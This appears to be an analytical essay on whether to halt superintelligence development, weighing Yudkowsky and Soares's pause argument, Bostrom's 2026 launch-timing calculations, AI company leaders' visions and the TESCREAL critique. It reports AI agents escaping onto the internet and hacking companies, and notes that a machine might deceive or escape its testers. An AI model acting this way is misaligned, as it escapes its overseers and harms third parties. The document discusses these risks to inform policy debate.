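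Scott Alexander, who in 2014 hoped for a superintelligent "Gardener", now also supports a global pause. According to Mowshowitz (2026), he objects to campaigners who mainly urge people to stop unilaterally. *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Mowshowitz's reply, defends those campaigners.

### What people alive now would lose

In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, part of the book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares write that they would consider it "a great tragedy" if humanity never created smarter-than-human minds. They agree that such minds could cure diseases far sooner, so more people would die during a delay if a superintelligence built now would help people. But they expect one built now to kill "exactly the same people" instead. They call the choice between building now and never building a false dichotomy, because people can also take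 the time to do it properly.

For people who are already ill or old, Soares and Yudkowsky recommend faster work on gene therapy and cancer vaccines, with help from narrow AI systems that can't do much else, and preserving people's brains after death until medicine can revive them. They call it "mustache-twirling villainy" to risk every life on Earth for a small chance of personal immortality, and argue that even someone willing to do so would have better odds with brain preservation.

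If Soares and Yudkowsky are right about the size of the danger, it is hard to disagree with them. In October 2026 Soares said there was a better than even chance that humanity has less than ten years left (Gioino, 2026, *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn't added to his 401(k) in a decade*). Fewer than one in ten people alive today would normally die within ten years. If Soares is right, AI is at least five times as likely to kill the average person in that time as all other causes combined.

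People who think superintelligence would probably go well have a much stronger objection to a halt. A fifty-year halt would outlast roughly half the people now alive, who might miss some of the benefits of superintelligence. Ordinary medicine may save many of them, but Yudkowsky and Soares themselves say that superintelligence could do so far faster. Brain preservation is a poor substitute if alignment is likely to succeed, since nobody has yet revived a preserved person. A 5% chance of revival is better than a 0.5% chance that superintelligence goes well, but much worse than a 50% chance. Bostrom's 2026 answer to the book starts from the interests of people alive now.

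Yudkowsky and Soares add that nobody has asked the sick whether they want to endanger their families for a possible cure, or asked the families. MIRI repeated the point in a November 2026 advertising campaign, and its chief executive complained in a statement quoted in *rcc's Shortform* (2026) that the public never agreed to the risks. But nobody has asked the sick whether they agree to a halt either, and some would surely refuse. The better argument for a halt is that racing ahead would endanger billions of people who are not dying and have much less to gain.

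### How long a halt should last, and how it might end

Yudkowsky and Soares say that a halt should not last forever. In *Can a monitoring regime last forever?*, another part of the supplement, they guess that keeping humanity at its present level permanently would require draconian control over what people think and do. Even without such control, they would consider a permanent halt a poor choice, because they want humanity's descendants to explore the stars and become whatever they wish.

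This is the clearest statement of their view on relinquishment, because it applies even to a ban that would hold without oppression. They would reject such a ban because of the future it would prevent, so they still accept the argument from forfeited benefits. But they accept it only as a reason to oppose relinquishment, and can still demand a pause.

Yudkowsky and Soares suggest using several decades to make people much more intelligent through biotechnology. They want researchers clear-headed enough never to predict that a project will finish on time and on budget unless it will. Scientists today learn largely by trial and error, which they think will not work for superintelligence because the first serious error could kill everyone. In 2008 Yudkowsky had warned that enhancing people might be no easier or safer than building Friendly AI. He and Soares now say that enhancement poses no serious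 risk to the world.

The plan is slow because a child whose parents chose or edited its genes would need at least twenty years to become a researcher. Only a method that works on adults could make the halt much shorter. In a written statement to a US Senate forum, Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief executive, said that solving alignment might require a "plausibly multi-generational" effort, though he thought it solvable in principle. Greater intelligence might not be enough, since enhanced researchers could also find quicker ways to build dangerous AI, and some might want to use them.

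Simply giving today's researchers more time has a similar problem. Yudkowsky and Soares expect people studying existing language models to learn how to build much more efficient AIs long before learning how to align them. A halt therefore has to restrict some research as well as the construction of new machines, and restricting research could slow the work that is supposed to end the halt.

A temporary ban can also become permanent without anyone planning it. DebateUS's *Debating Superintelligence*, a guide for debaters, considers a ban that would end only when superintelligence was shown to be safe and the public accepted it. Neither condition has a clear endpoint, and many people have opposed nuclear power and genetically modified food for decades despite scientific evidence of their safety. Supporters of superintelligence would eventually have to argue that its benefits justify relaxing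 the conditions, and opponents could cite any remaining uncertainty.

LessWrong readers raised the same worry about MIRI's treaty. In the comments on *New report*, one commenter answered the objection that the treaty has no exit plan by pointing out that it creates an international body that can change the rules. This body could relax them once developers began to produce credible evidence that their systems were safe. The commenter thought specifying anything more detailed now would be fake precision.

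That seems reasonable, since nobody knows what the evidence will look like. But a body with the power to end the halt may have a strong incentive to keep it going. People would blame its officials for a catastrophe, but hardly anyone would blame them for cures that arrived twenty years late. Kurzweil made the same complaint about the regulators of new medicines.

Another reason Yudkowsky and Soares think a halt will end is that they doubt anyone can stop AI research completely. They think researchers will eventually find more efficient methods or some rogue group will get around the ban. This makes permanent stagnation less likely, but if a rogue group ends the halt before anyone has solved alignment, they expect everyone to die. They therefore have to hope that the halt lasts long enough for people to solve alignment and that governments then agree to lift it.

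### How low is the chance of success?

Wanting superintelligence is consistent with wanting a halt if the chance of success now is very low, its benefits will still be available later, and people can end the halt. The first condition matters most, because a low enough chance of success makes even a badly designed halt worthwhile.

In the first section's comparison, suppose that the only downside of waiting is the risk that the halt becomes permanent, and that success would be so valuable that a world without superintelligence is worth almost nothing in comparison. If the chance of success is *p* now and *q* after a halt, waiting is better as long as the risk of a permanent halt is below 1 − *p*/*q*. The chances below are illustrations, though Yudkowsky once told a journalist that AI had a 99.5% chance of killing him.

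| Chance of success now | Chance after a halt | Waiting is better if the risk of a permanent halt is below |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 50% | 99% |
| 40% | 80% | 50% |
| 90% | 95% | About 5% |

With the first row's odds, a halt would be the better choice even if it were almost certain to be permanent. The same formula applies to benefits lost through delay. Even if waiting meant that 98 out of 100 people now alive missed the benefits, someone who cared only about how many of them benefited should still wait. With the last row's odds, a small risk that the halt would be permanent is enough to make building now the better choice. People who agree about how wonderful superintelligence could be can therefore reach opposite conclusions about a halt.

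Yudkowsky and Soares's low estimate depends on current methods. The reasoning is in *The Problem* (2025), where Bensinger, Soares, Yudkowsky and others argue that AI will not stop at the human level, that a superintelligence will very likely pursue goals, that these will very likely be the wrong ones, and that building it with the wrong goals would be lethally dangerous. Better methods could raise the estimate, so Yudkowsky and Soares don't treat superintelligence as something to avoid forever.

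Critics have disputed several of these steps. *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, a review in The Argument, points out that the book barely argues for its premise that nobody can soon build a superintelligence without also giving it the ability to develop and pursue long-term goals. If that premise is false, people might build a machine that answers questions honestly and with superhuman skill but has no plans of its own. It could help find cures without having goals that conflict with human survival. A halt would then forfeit benefits that people could have had fairly safely.

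*The Problem* defends the premise, so the gap is more in the book than in MIRI's case as a whole. The premise also seems more plausible for a machine that carries out long projects than for one that only answers questions. But companies are building agents that carry out long projects, so showing that a safer kind of machine is possible is not enough unless someone also stops the companies from building these agents.

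Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, complain that the book offers almost no empirical evidence. They work at the AI company Mechanize and say that critics accuse their work of endangering the world, so they have a stake in the answer. A reader of their essay replied that an argument about a future machine can be sound even if nobody has observed the machine. That is true, and such an argument can be a good reason to worry, but it is a weaker basis for 99.5% confidence because it can fail at any of several uncertain steps. If four independent steps each had a 90% chance of being right, the chance that all four were right would be only 66%.

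Writing one year after the book, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) described how AI agents at OpenAI got out onto the internet and, by July 2026, were hacking other companies. The incidents show that developers can lose control of systems much weaker than a superintelligence. They don't settle whether developers could learn from such failures in time. Many critics of Yudkowsky and Soares expect that they could, but Yudkowsky and Soares doubt it.

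People less certain of disaster than Yudkowsky and Soares can still want a halt. Zvi Mowshowitz, in his *Book Review*, thought it probably true that everyone would die if anyone built superintelligence under anything like current conditions, which would put the chance of success now below 50%. As the table's middle row shows, he should still favour a halt if it would double that chance, but he has far more reason than Yudkowsky or Soares to care whether anyone can end the halt.

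## Bostrom's 2026 argument for building superintelligence without appeal to utopia

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if anyone builds superintelligence, everyone will die. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) replies that everyone will also die if nobody builds it, most of them within a few decades. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks a superintelligence could cure their diseases and reverse ageing.

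He therefore rejected the comparison between building superintelligence and playing Russian roulette. He instead compared humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a bypass operation. The operation might kill the patient today. Without it, the risk of dying on any one day is small, but it adds up, and the disease is eventually fatal. The patient could wait for a better surgeon but might die first.

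Bostrom took a person-affecting view, which leaves out the vast number of future lives he had based "Astronomical Waste" on. He also set aside "arcane" matters such as aliens and digital minds. He had noted in 2014 that a person-affecting view favours speed, and in 2026 he tried to work out how much.

### The simplest calculation

Bostrom assumed that the average person has 40 years left to live. If superintelligence succeeds, medicine keeps everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy twenty-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07%. At that rate, people live another 1,400 years on average. If superintelligence fails, everyone dies at once.

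If the risk of failure is *x*, building now gives people (1 − *x*) × 1,400 years on average. This is more than 40 years as long as *x* is below 97%. In the first section's calculation, this corresponds to *U* = 1,400 / 40 = 35.

The limit applies only to a choice between building now and never building. It also assumes that a life 35 times as long is 35 times as good, but Bostrom pointed out that few people would toss a coin to either double their remaining years or die immediately. In the discussion below the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he wrote that he had picked 1,400 somewhat arbitrarily and that it could be highly misleading to call a 97% risk "acceptable". He only wanted to show that life expectancy can rise even when the risk is high.

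### How long to wait for a better surgeon

Bostrom then added the option of waiting while researchers make superintelligence safer. If the risk of failure is 50% today and each year of research removes a tenth of the remaining risk, the first year cuts the risk to 45%. This raises the chance of success by a tenth, from 50% to 55%. The wait is worthwhile because that gain outweighs the loss of the one person in forty who dies during the year in the model.

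The time to launch is after 9.4 years, when the risk is about 19%. Waiting another year would reduce the risk by less than two percentage points and raise the chance of success by only about 2%, while 2.5% of people would still die of other causes.

The best date depends on how much people value future years. At a 3% discount rate, a year of life counts for 3% less for each year people have to wait for it. Centuries of extra life are then worth much less today, so there is less reason to hurry. If life after superintelligence is better as well as longer, the reason to hurry becomes stronger again.

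| Assumptions, added one at a time | Best delay | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| All years count equally | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 3% discount rate | 11.3 years | 15% |
| Life after success is twice as good | 6.7 years | 25% |
| Extra years matter less to people who already have many | 8.4 years | 21% |

The best time to launch also depends on how quickly research reduces the risk. If researchers removed 90% of the remaining risk each year, a wait of 1.7 years would be enough. If they removed only 1% a year, waiting would achieve so little that, with all years counting equally, the best choice would be to launch at once and accept a 50% chance that everyone dies.

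These delays are probably too short even on Bostrom's own terms. His figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year, or 0.8% of the world's people. In the model 2.5% die each year, because he gave everyone the same constant risk to get an average remaining life of 40 years. Most real deaths come in old age, so fewer people would die during a short delay than the model implies. With realistic death rates, the best delay in the first row would be well over ten years.

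### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

Bostrom expected safety research to advance fastest just after someone builds an AGI, when researchers can test the actual machine and use it to help them. In his examples, they remove risk at an annual rate of 70% for the first three or four months, 25% for the following year, and less after that. He summarised the resulting advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that people should move quickly until they can build AGI, and then be ready to pause for some months or a few years before deploying it fully.

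In one of Bostrom's scenarios, AGI is five years away, the risk that it kills everyone starts at 50%, and research before AGI removes only 5% of the remaining risk each year. If people could choose the date, they would do best to skip those five years, pause for 1.3 years once they had AGI, and then launch at a risk of about 26%. If they instead waited the five years and then paused for just as long, the risk would be about 20%. Skipping the wait therefore adds six percentage points of risk but brings the launch forward by five years.

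Bostrom's advice assumes the burst of progress. It also assumes that all the danger comes at launch, so that a finished AGI in a laboratory threatens nobody. Yudkowsky and Soares would reject both assumptions. If the machine can escape or deceive the people testing it, the laboratory may be the most dangerous place to keep it.

Bostrom was wary of pauses that depend on governments. He found a pause in which the leading developer spends its lead on extra precautions relatively attractive, because it ends when a competitor catches up. A strictly enforced international ban has no such limit and might become permanent. He compared this to a swimmer who resolves to get into cold water but keeps thinking "not today". The delay could also continue indefinitely if the people in charge are always healthy and middle-aged, since each new group would have its own reasons to wait. He added that his analysis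 does not by itself support any particular policy.

### Longer lives or better ones?

Bostrom did not have to describe a wonderful future to reach the 97% limit. By his formula, the limit would still be 71% if life after superintelligence were only a tenth as good as life now. People can therefore make the argument from forfeited benefits without hoping for a eutopia or a civilisation among the stars, as long as they want to stay alive and believe that superintelligence is the way to do it.

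Quality of life matters much more if people gain only a few years or discount distant ones. The table shows the highest risk worth taking when the only alternative is never to build superintelligence. The last row applies Bostrom's 3% discount rate to his simplest model.

| Life expectancy after success | Equally good life | Twice as good | Ten times as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 years | 97% | 99% | 99.7% |
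| 60 years | 33% | 67% | 93% |
| 1,400 years, discounted at 3% | 44% | 72% | 94% |

With discounting, 1,400 years count for about as much as 33 years now, and 40 years for about 18. Success is then worth less than two ordinary lives unless life also improves. Bostrom assumed in his fuller models that life becomes twice as good, so those models depend heavily on the promise of a better life.

Even so, no improvement is large enough to make waiting pointless. In the example that starts at a 50% risk, people who discount the future at 3% should still wait about three and a half years even if superintelligence would make their lives a million times better, because they gain nothing if the launch kills them.

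Bostrom came closest to describing a utopia when he discussed the view that a human life is like a cup, which is full after about seventy years. Someone with this view has little to gain from another thousand years and should want superintelligence much later. Bostrom replied that long life looks unappealing because old age now brings illness, pain and loneliness. He asked readers to imagine being healthy again, with friends and family around them, in a world "teeming with marvels". He also cited a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two thirds of whom would give up at most one month of a remaining year in return for excellent health. The study is good evidence that old and sick people want to live, but it doesn't show that they would want thirteen more centuries, and for that Bostrom relied on the marvels he had asked readers to imagine.

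Bostrom's book *Deep Utopia* (2024) is about what people would do with all that time. It assumes that superintelligence has gone well and machines do all the necessary work, and argues that human life could still be meaningful. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström suspects that most readers would respond to the book's scenarios with "yuck". Suppose they are right, and such a life is only half as good as life today. If all years count equally, a risk of up to 94% is still worth taking. With the 3% discount, superintelligence isn't worth having even if it is perfectly safe. The 2026 paper's argument therefore works without the book's conclusion only if people care about the distant future of their own lives almost as much as next year.

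Some outcomes could be much worse than boredom. One commenter feared that powerful people would align a superintelligence with themselves and keep everyone else in servitude forever. Another asked what would happen if only billionaires got the longer lives. Bostrom's models include neither possibility, because in them everyone either lives much longer or dies.

Bostrom called himself a fretful optimist in a May 2026 WIRED interview, *Nick Bostrom Has a Plan for Humanity's 'Big Retirement'*. The interview's introduction describes the paper as quite a leap from his earlier dark musings about AI. That overstates the change, because in 2003 he already wanted people to build superintelligence carefully but soon. The introduction also mentions only a "small chance" of annihilation, whereas he found that a large chance could be worth accepting.

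### Whose interests count

Häggström counts Bostrom among the biggest influences on his thinking about AI, but the paper infuriated him. He objected that it considers only people alive today, and that it measures how well their lives go while mostly ignoring what they want, which for many includes humanity continuing after they die. Bostrom did allow for people's concern for others, but only for others who are alive now. He thought these concerns would roughly cancel out, since grandparents might accept a delay for their grandchildren's sake and grandchildren might want to hurry for their grandparents' sake.

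A reader tested how much this omission matters by rerunning the first timing model for people who would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. With a starting risk of 20% that falls by a tenth each year, the best delay grows from 8 months to 11 years. These people can still expect to live 1,008 years, down from 1,120, and the risk at launch drops from about 19% to about 6%. This is one of the most damaging results in the debate, because even a modest concern for posterity removes most of the reason to hurry.

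Bostrom replied that he would not argue that the person-affecting view is correct, or endorse it all things considered. He thought it might deserve some seats in a "moral parliament" of different views, so it was worth finding out what it implies. He had planned to analyse the timing from an impersonal perspective as well, but put that off and admitted he might never do it. He also argued that governments come closer to serving their living citizens than to serving all possible future people.

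Bostrom's reply is a fair defence of his calculations, since philosophers often work out the consequences of views they don't hold, but it is a weaker defence of how he presented them. He wrote without qualification that surgery is the appropriate analogy. Unlike a failed operation, which kills one patient, a superintelligence that goes wrong would also prevent all later generations from existing. Häggström accused him of setting up a way to disown a reckless recommendation if challenged. Another critic predicted that people would quote the paper loosely in favour of acceleration, and Bostrom conceded that this was plausible.

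Häggström also complained that the paper does not discuss consent. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds a superintelligence. Bostrom replied to a similar objection that a patient normally makes the final decision about surgery, and that someone can analyse the choice without settling who should make it. But launching a superintelligence would affect eight billion people, who would not all choose the same date. Bostrom noted that old, ill or poor people generally have more to gain from an early launch than young and comfortable people. He thought that giving extra weight to the worst off would therefore make the best date earlier.

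One reader used a thought experiment to show that average life expectancy is a poor measure of fairness. Killing 97% of people at random so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years would give about the same average as a 97% risk of everyone dying together, but hardly anyone would agree to it. The reader argued that Bostrom's gamble is worse, since in most cases it leaves no survivors to carry on. Bostrom answered that the simplest model ignores how benefits are distributed, and that killing people in a lottery may be morally different from letting technology advance.

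### Living longer without superintelligence

The comparison with surgery works only if the patient has no other treatment. Several readers objected that ordinary medicine, perhaps with help from narrower AI, might defeat ageing in time for many people now alive. Bostrom wrote that if people became confident that ageing would slow by 90% within five years, they might sensibly wait 50 years for superintelligence, because they would be less likely to die during that wait than during ten years at today's death rates. But he did not estimate how likely such a breakthrough is.

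The highest risk worth taking depends heavily on how likely medicine is to extend life without superintelligence. Suppose there is a 20% chance that medicine alone will give people 1,400 years, and that otherwise they have 40 years left. They can then expect an average of 312 years without superintelligence, and the highest risk worth taking falls from 97% to 78%. With a 50% chance, it falls to 49%. These figures overstate the benefit of medicine because they ignore everyone who would die before the treatment arrived. Many such deaths are likely because, as Bostrom noted, new treatments need long trials and then take years to reach most of the world.

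The paper also leaves out brain preservation, which Yudkowsky and Soares recommend to people who can't wait. Bostrom told a reader that existing methods may have a decent chance of working but that hardly anyone uses them. He agreed that progress in preservation or longevity medicine would justify a later date for superintelligence. He also said that AI short of superintelligence might speed up research on ageing, which he saw as another reason for any pause to come as late as possible.

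## AI companies' pictures of a better world, and the charge that utopian belief drives the race

The people who run AI companies have some control over when superintelligence is launched, whereas Bostrom could only recommend a date. Three of them have described the world they hope to bring about. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote the longest account in October 2024. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, published "The Gentle Singularity" in June 2025, and Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, set out his plans that November.

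### A century of medicine in ten years

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei assumed that a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" would soon exist. He meant millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He asked what these copies could achieve in their first five to ten years.

He borrowed his method from economics. Extra intelligence helps only until something else runs short, just as an air force with too few planes gains little by hiring more pilots. Research is limited by how fast cells grow, by the lack of data in particle physics, and by the legal requirements for drug trials. He therefore rejected the idea of a singularity that transforms the world within days.

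Amodei expected AI to speed up biology about tenfold. He estimated that the field makes about one major discovery a year, such as the gene-editing method CRISPR, and that together these drive more than half of its progress. The same few people often make several of them. Many discoveries also come later than they could. Biologists had known since the 1980s about the bacterial defence system behind CRISPR, but took another 25 years to see that they could edit genes with it. Amodei concluded that biology is short of brilliant researchers, and that AI could fit the next 50 to 100 years of progress into five to ten.

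He expected this to bring cures for most mental illness, protection against nearly all infectious diseases, and a fall of 95% or more in cancer. He thought people might live to 150. Some of these guesses go beyond a compressed century. Cancer death rates have been falling by about 2% a year. At that pace, they would fall by 87% in a century, and a 95% cut would take about 150 years.

His "dream scenario" for sub-Saharan Africa also relies on optimistic arithmetic. If total income there grew by 20% a year, it would take the full ten years for income per person to rise from $2,000 to about $12,400, which is close to China's present level, and that assumes the population doesn't grow.

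In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, Suleyman (2025) promised a cheap AI companion for everyone who wants one, expert medical diagnosis, and abundant renewable energy before 2040. Altman predicted in 2024 that AI would fix the climate, establish a space colony and discover all of physics, but he stressed continuity in "The Gentle Singularity". McKay found the result almost anticlimactic in *Sam Altman says the Singularity is Here, and it's Disappointingly Boring*.

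Altman wrote that in the most important ways the 2030s may not be wildly different, because people will still love their families and swim in lakes. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, replied that people did those things in 1000 BCE, and that Altman was therefore promising little more than survival.

These pictures are much more modest than the early ones. In 2004 Yudkowsky counted octillions of future lives among the stakes. Amodei said little about space and thought mind uploading would probably take longer than ten years. He left such things out partly because he thinks they make the future look like a fantasy for a narrow subculture and put most people off.

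Amodei gives more detail than Yudkowsky about death rates and incomes, which experts can check, but less about what would make an ordinary day worth living, the question fun theory began with. Amodei enjoys swimming and video games although other people are better at them, so he expects people to go on enjoying such things when machines are better at everything. Yudkowsky disliked Iain M. Banks's Culture because its machines overshadow its people, whereas Amodei ends his essay by praising the Culture's values as a winning strategy.

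Rudolf and Florence, in "Positive visions for AI", noticed that hopes within AI safety had "paradoxically shrunk" as AI advanced. They blamed this partly on fear, since people who expect to die soon concentrate on staying alive. People who worked on policy also avoided science fiction to avoid looking weird, and recent progress drew researchers towards concrete problems in machine learning. The "effective accelerationists", who want technology to advance as fast as possible, became the optimists, but Rudolf and Florence complained that the accelerationists' visions went no further than valuable start-ups.

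They were describing an impression and had not counted anything. Soares, MacAskill and Bostrom kept writing about enormous futures. But the impression fits Amodei, who wrote about a nearer future so that people outside the movement would take him seriously.

### Who decides what is good

Under CEV, a superintelligence would estimate what people would want if they were wiser. The company leaders mostly leave the decision to people as they are now. This avoids guessing what an idealised humanity would choose, but living people disagree, and someone has to decide whose view counts.

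Amodei admits that his vision contains values and political choices that some people will reject, but he thinks most attempts to imagine a good world produce similar results. Hardly anyone thinks children should die of a disease that doctors could prevent, and people who accept this can easily come to think that everyone's children deserve treatment. He expects many such small agreements to add up to democracy and the rule of law. Yudkowsky similarly hoped that hatreds would cancel out and kindness would not. Amodei's assumption is safer, because people can agree about practical matters such as vaccines even if they disagree about the future of the galaxies.

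Amodei did not expect the agreement to prevail on its own. He saw no strong reason to think AI would favour democracy, since AI also improves propaganda and surveillance. His plan was for a coalition of democracies to get ahead in powerful AI, keep advanced chips from its adversaries, and win other countries over with a mixture of military superiority and shared benefits. China's government would eventually have to choose between joining on the coalition's terms and falling behind, whereas CEV would give a Chinese citizen's wishes the same weight as an American's.

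Altman wanted companies to solve alignment and then make superintelligence cheap, widely available and not too concentrated in anyone's hands. OpenAI likewise promises to empower people broadly rather than let a few companies, governments or individuals hold the power. According to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered in too few hands* (2026), Altman told an interviewer in August that the right approach is "for people to deeply control the future".

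These promises are about how people will steer AI systems once they exist. Owning a cheap system doesn't give someone who would prefer that nobody built them any say in whether they are built.

### What the leaders think a halt would cost

Suleyman comes closest to arguing that halting AI would forfeit its benefits. He wrote that without AI, the gains of the next few decades "look much harder to come by". But he also wrote that people should reject any technology that fails to make lives happier and healthier. He had met nobody with a reassuring answer to how people could control a machine that keeps getting smarter, and he pointed out that they would have to keep controlling it for ever.

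He therefore wants AI systems that have limited autonomy and each specialise in a field such as medicine. He expects them to provide almost all the benefits of AI without the most extreme risks. He calls this "humanist superintelligence", although Bostrom's definition of superintelligence would exclude a machine that only diagnoses illness, just as it excluded Deep Blue.

His main example is a Microsoft system that correctly diagnosed 85% of a set of very hard medical cases. He wrote that doctors manage about 20% at best and order many more expensive tests.

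If specialised systems can do most of the good, people would lose little by giving up general superintelligence. Suleyman's position is therefore a good argument for a ban, though he doesn't call for one. The argument is less convincing for ageing than for diagnosis. Amodei expects the great medical advances to come from AIs that act as biologists, choosing and running their own experiments, and that work may need more autonomy than Suleyman wants to allow.

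Amodei's forecast also implies that a halt would postpone most of the cures rather than prevent them, because he estimated what AI would achieve in a decade by asking what human biologists would achieve in a century without it. Many people who are now twenty might still live to benefit, but few who are now sixty would.

His figures also lower the highest acceptable risk in Bostrom's simplest calculation from 97% to about 65%. Someone with 40 years left who gains another 75 from a doubled lifespan has 115, and 1 − 40/115 is about 65%. The acceptable risk is lower still if ordinary medicine would have lengthened that person's life anyway.

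One reason Amodei gave for usually talking about AI's risks was that people could still change them, whereas he thought market forces would bring many of the benefits whatever Anthropic did. He did not use the benefits to argue for haste.

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, Amodei called the idea of stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, "fundamentally untenable". He wrote that the method for building powerful AI is simple, so if one company holds back, others will build it nearly as fast. If every company in the democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would carry on, and nobody has a way to enforce an agreement with them. Yudkowsky gave Joy much the same answer in 2000, and the argument would apply even if AI promised only modest benefits, such as cheaper software.

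Amodei is also more hopeful about alignment than Yudkowsky. He doubts that training must produce a machine that pursues one goal no matter the consequences, because Anthropic's researchers have found that models learn a wide range of humanlike characters from their training text. He still considers misalignment a real danger, but thinks there are good odds of success if people act decisively and carefully. Someone who believes this has less reason to wait, so Amodei and Soares could want the same cures and still disagree about halting AI.

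Altman's essay, which Clark (2025) copied to a mailing list in *The Gentle Singularity*, opens with a metaphor that makes it seem too late to stop: "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." Nothing that crosses a black hole's event horizon can come back. The metaphor doesn't show that AI development is past stopping, since governments can still close data centres.

### Whether superintelligence would deliver the benefits

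*What Good is Superintelligent AI?*, a 2025 philosophy paper, disputes the expected benefits of superintelligence. Most people who argue about halting AI take those benefits for granted and disagree about the danger. The paper is aimed at people who would build power-hungry data centres and accept a worse climate now in the hope that superintelligence will repair it later.

The argument is that there is no single scale on which more intelligence is always more useful. Bats, caterpillars and chimpanzees are intelligent in different ways, and an ability that helps one might only waste another's energy. Anyone who promises that a superintelligence will end poverty therefore has to explain which abilities it would use.

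A machine with every possible ability might solve any solvable problem, but nobody knows how to build one, and its calculations could take too long to be useful. A more limited machine is more realistic, but it might lack the ability the problem requires.

Even an AI with the right abilities might not be able to solve poverty or climate change. These problems persist partly because solving them would require large numbers of people to act against their short-term interests. A solution has to work, arrive in time and be morally acceptable to everyone, and there may not be one that meets all three conditions.

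This last point is the strongest, and Amodei conceded much of it. He was less confident about economic growth and inequality than about medicine, and he saw no structural reason for AI to bring peace. The objection is weaker against his medical forecast, because he identified what limits progress in biology and explained why more intelligence would help.

The paper's doubts that AI could progress beyond a few specific skills now look mistaken. According to Amodei, by January 2026 models were making progress on unsolved mathematical problems, and some of the strongest engineers he had met were handing almost all their coding to AI.

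The paper also goes too far in concluding that, without extraordinary evidence of success, failure is much more likely, since a lack of evidence leaves the odds uncertain. But even a more modest conclusion affects the case for a halt. A superintelligence that cured diseases but left politics much as it is would be worth less than the early writers hoped, so people should demand better odds before building it.

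### The TESCREAL argument

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), and the philosopher Émile Torres think that utopian promises explain why the race to build AGI began. Their paper "The TESCREAL Bundle" came out in the journal First Monday in April 2024. The acronym stands for seven overlapping movements:

- *Transhumanism*, the source of much of the early hope for superintelligence.
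- *Extropianism*, a branch of transhumanism from around 1990 that looked forward to limitless growth in intelligence and lifespan.
- *Singularitarianism*, the creed of Yudkowsky's *Principles*.
- *Cosmism*, the hope that people will merge with their technology and spread through the universe. Goertzel has promoted a modern version.
- *Rationalism*, here meaning the community around LessWrong that tries to reason more accurately.
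- *Effective altruism*, the attempt to use evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible.
- *Longtermism*, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority.

Gebru and Torres trace the bundle back to the twentieth-century eugenics movement. According to Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, they coined the acronym while Torres was curating a series of articles on modern eugenics. They also argue that believers use the threat of human extinction to justify expensive or harmful projects, and that engineers can't properly test a system as vaguely defined as AGI.

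In *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Jaiswal (2025) summarises the case, which rests partly on who founded and funded the companies. Much of this history is accurate. Altman has said that Yudkowsky got him interested in AGI, as Rudolf and Florence mention. DeepMind's founders met Peter Thiel, an early investor, through the Singularity Summit, a conference that Yudkowsky's institute ran. Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, who has long paid for research on existential risk, led Anthropic's first large funding round.

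The link with eugenics is real too, but it proves less. Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism", was also president of the British Eugenics Society. That doesn't show what an engineer at OpenAI wants today, and CEV gave everyone's wishes equal standing, which eugenicists would have rejected. But Gebru and Torres could fairly call Soares and Yudkowsky's plan to enhance human intelligence eugenic, even if parents rather than governments make the choices.

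Gebru and Torres's causal claim goes further than the history. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* presents this way of thinking as the motive for much of the effort to build AGI, and Torres writes in *TESCREAL* that the race "emerged out of" the movement. The evidence supports this if it means that believers helped start the companies. But to show that belief keeps the companies racing, Gebru and Torres would need a reason to think the companies would slow down without it, and a list of founders and funders can't provide one.

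### Belief, money and rivals

Brennan, in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, asks whether the label is informative. It groups together people who want opposite things. Yudkowsky, who belongs to several of the seven movements, wants governments to stop everyone from building superintelligence, while effective accelerationists want it built as fast as possible.

Torres answers that accelerationists and effective altruists share a vision of the future. That is largely true, even of Soares and Yudkowsky. But people with that vision can demand either full speed or a worldwide halt, so the vision doesn't explain why companies choose speed.

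Profit and rivalry would explain that choice even without utopian belief. Amodei estimates that AI could make trillions of dollars a year, and calls this the trap because the prize is so attractive that civilisation can hardly restrain itself. Rudolf and Florence, who want the companies to be more ambitious about the future, complain that Alphabet's corporate structure has absorbed DeepMind and that OpenAI is increasingly run for profit.

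Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race* quotes OpenAI's charter, which defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at "most economically valuable work". A shareholder could want such systems without caring about immortality or space settlement.

Belief probably did more than money to start the race. DeepMind and OpenAI set out to build AGI when nobody had anything like it to sell, and OpenAI began as a nonprofit. Money and rivalry probably do more to sustain the race now. If so, talking the founders out of their utopian hopes would no longer stop it, because investors could hire people who don't share those hopes.

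The leaders' essays are weak evidence of their motives, since a promise to cure cancer also attracts staff and customers. Amodei himself worried that companies sound like propagandists when they talk about benefits, and he disliked leaders who speak like prophets leading their people to salvation.

Gebru and Torres want researchers to stop pursuing AGI and build systems for defined tasks, which they can test for safety. Suleyman, who co-founded DeepMind, also recommends specialised systems, but he wants these to be superhuman and still uses the word "superintelligence".

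### Whether companies with these hopes will slow down

In January 2026, Amodei saw a path to only "a slight moderation" in the pace of AI development. He argued that export controls on chips would hold authoritarian countries back for a few years, and that democracies could use some of that lead to build more carefully. He added that much stronger action may eventually become necessary, but he wanted stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger first.

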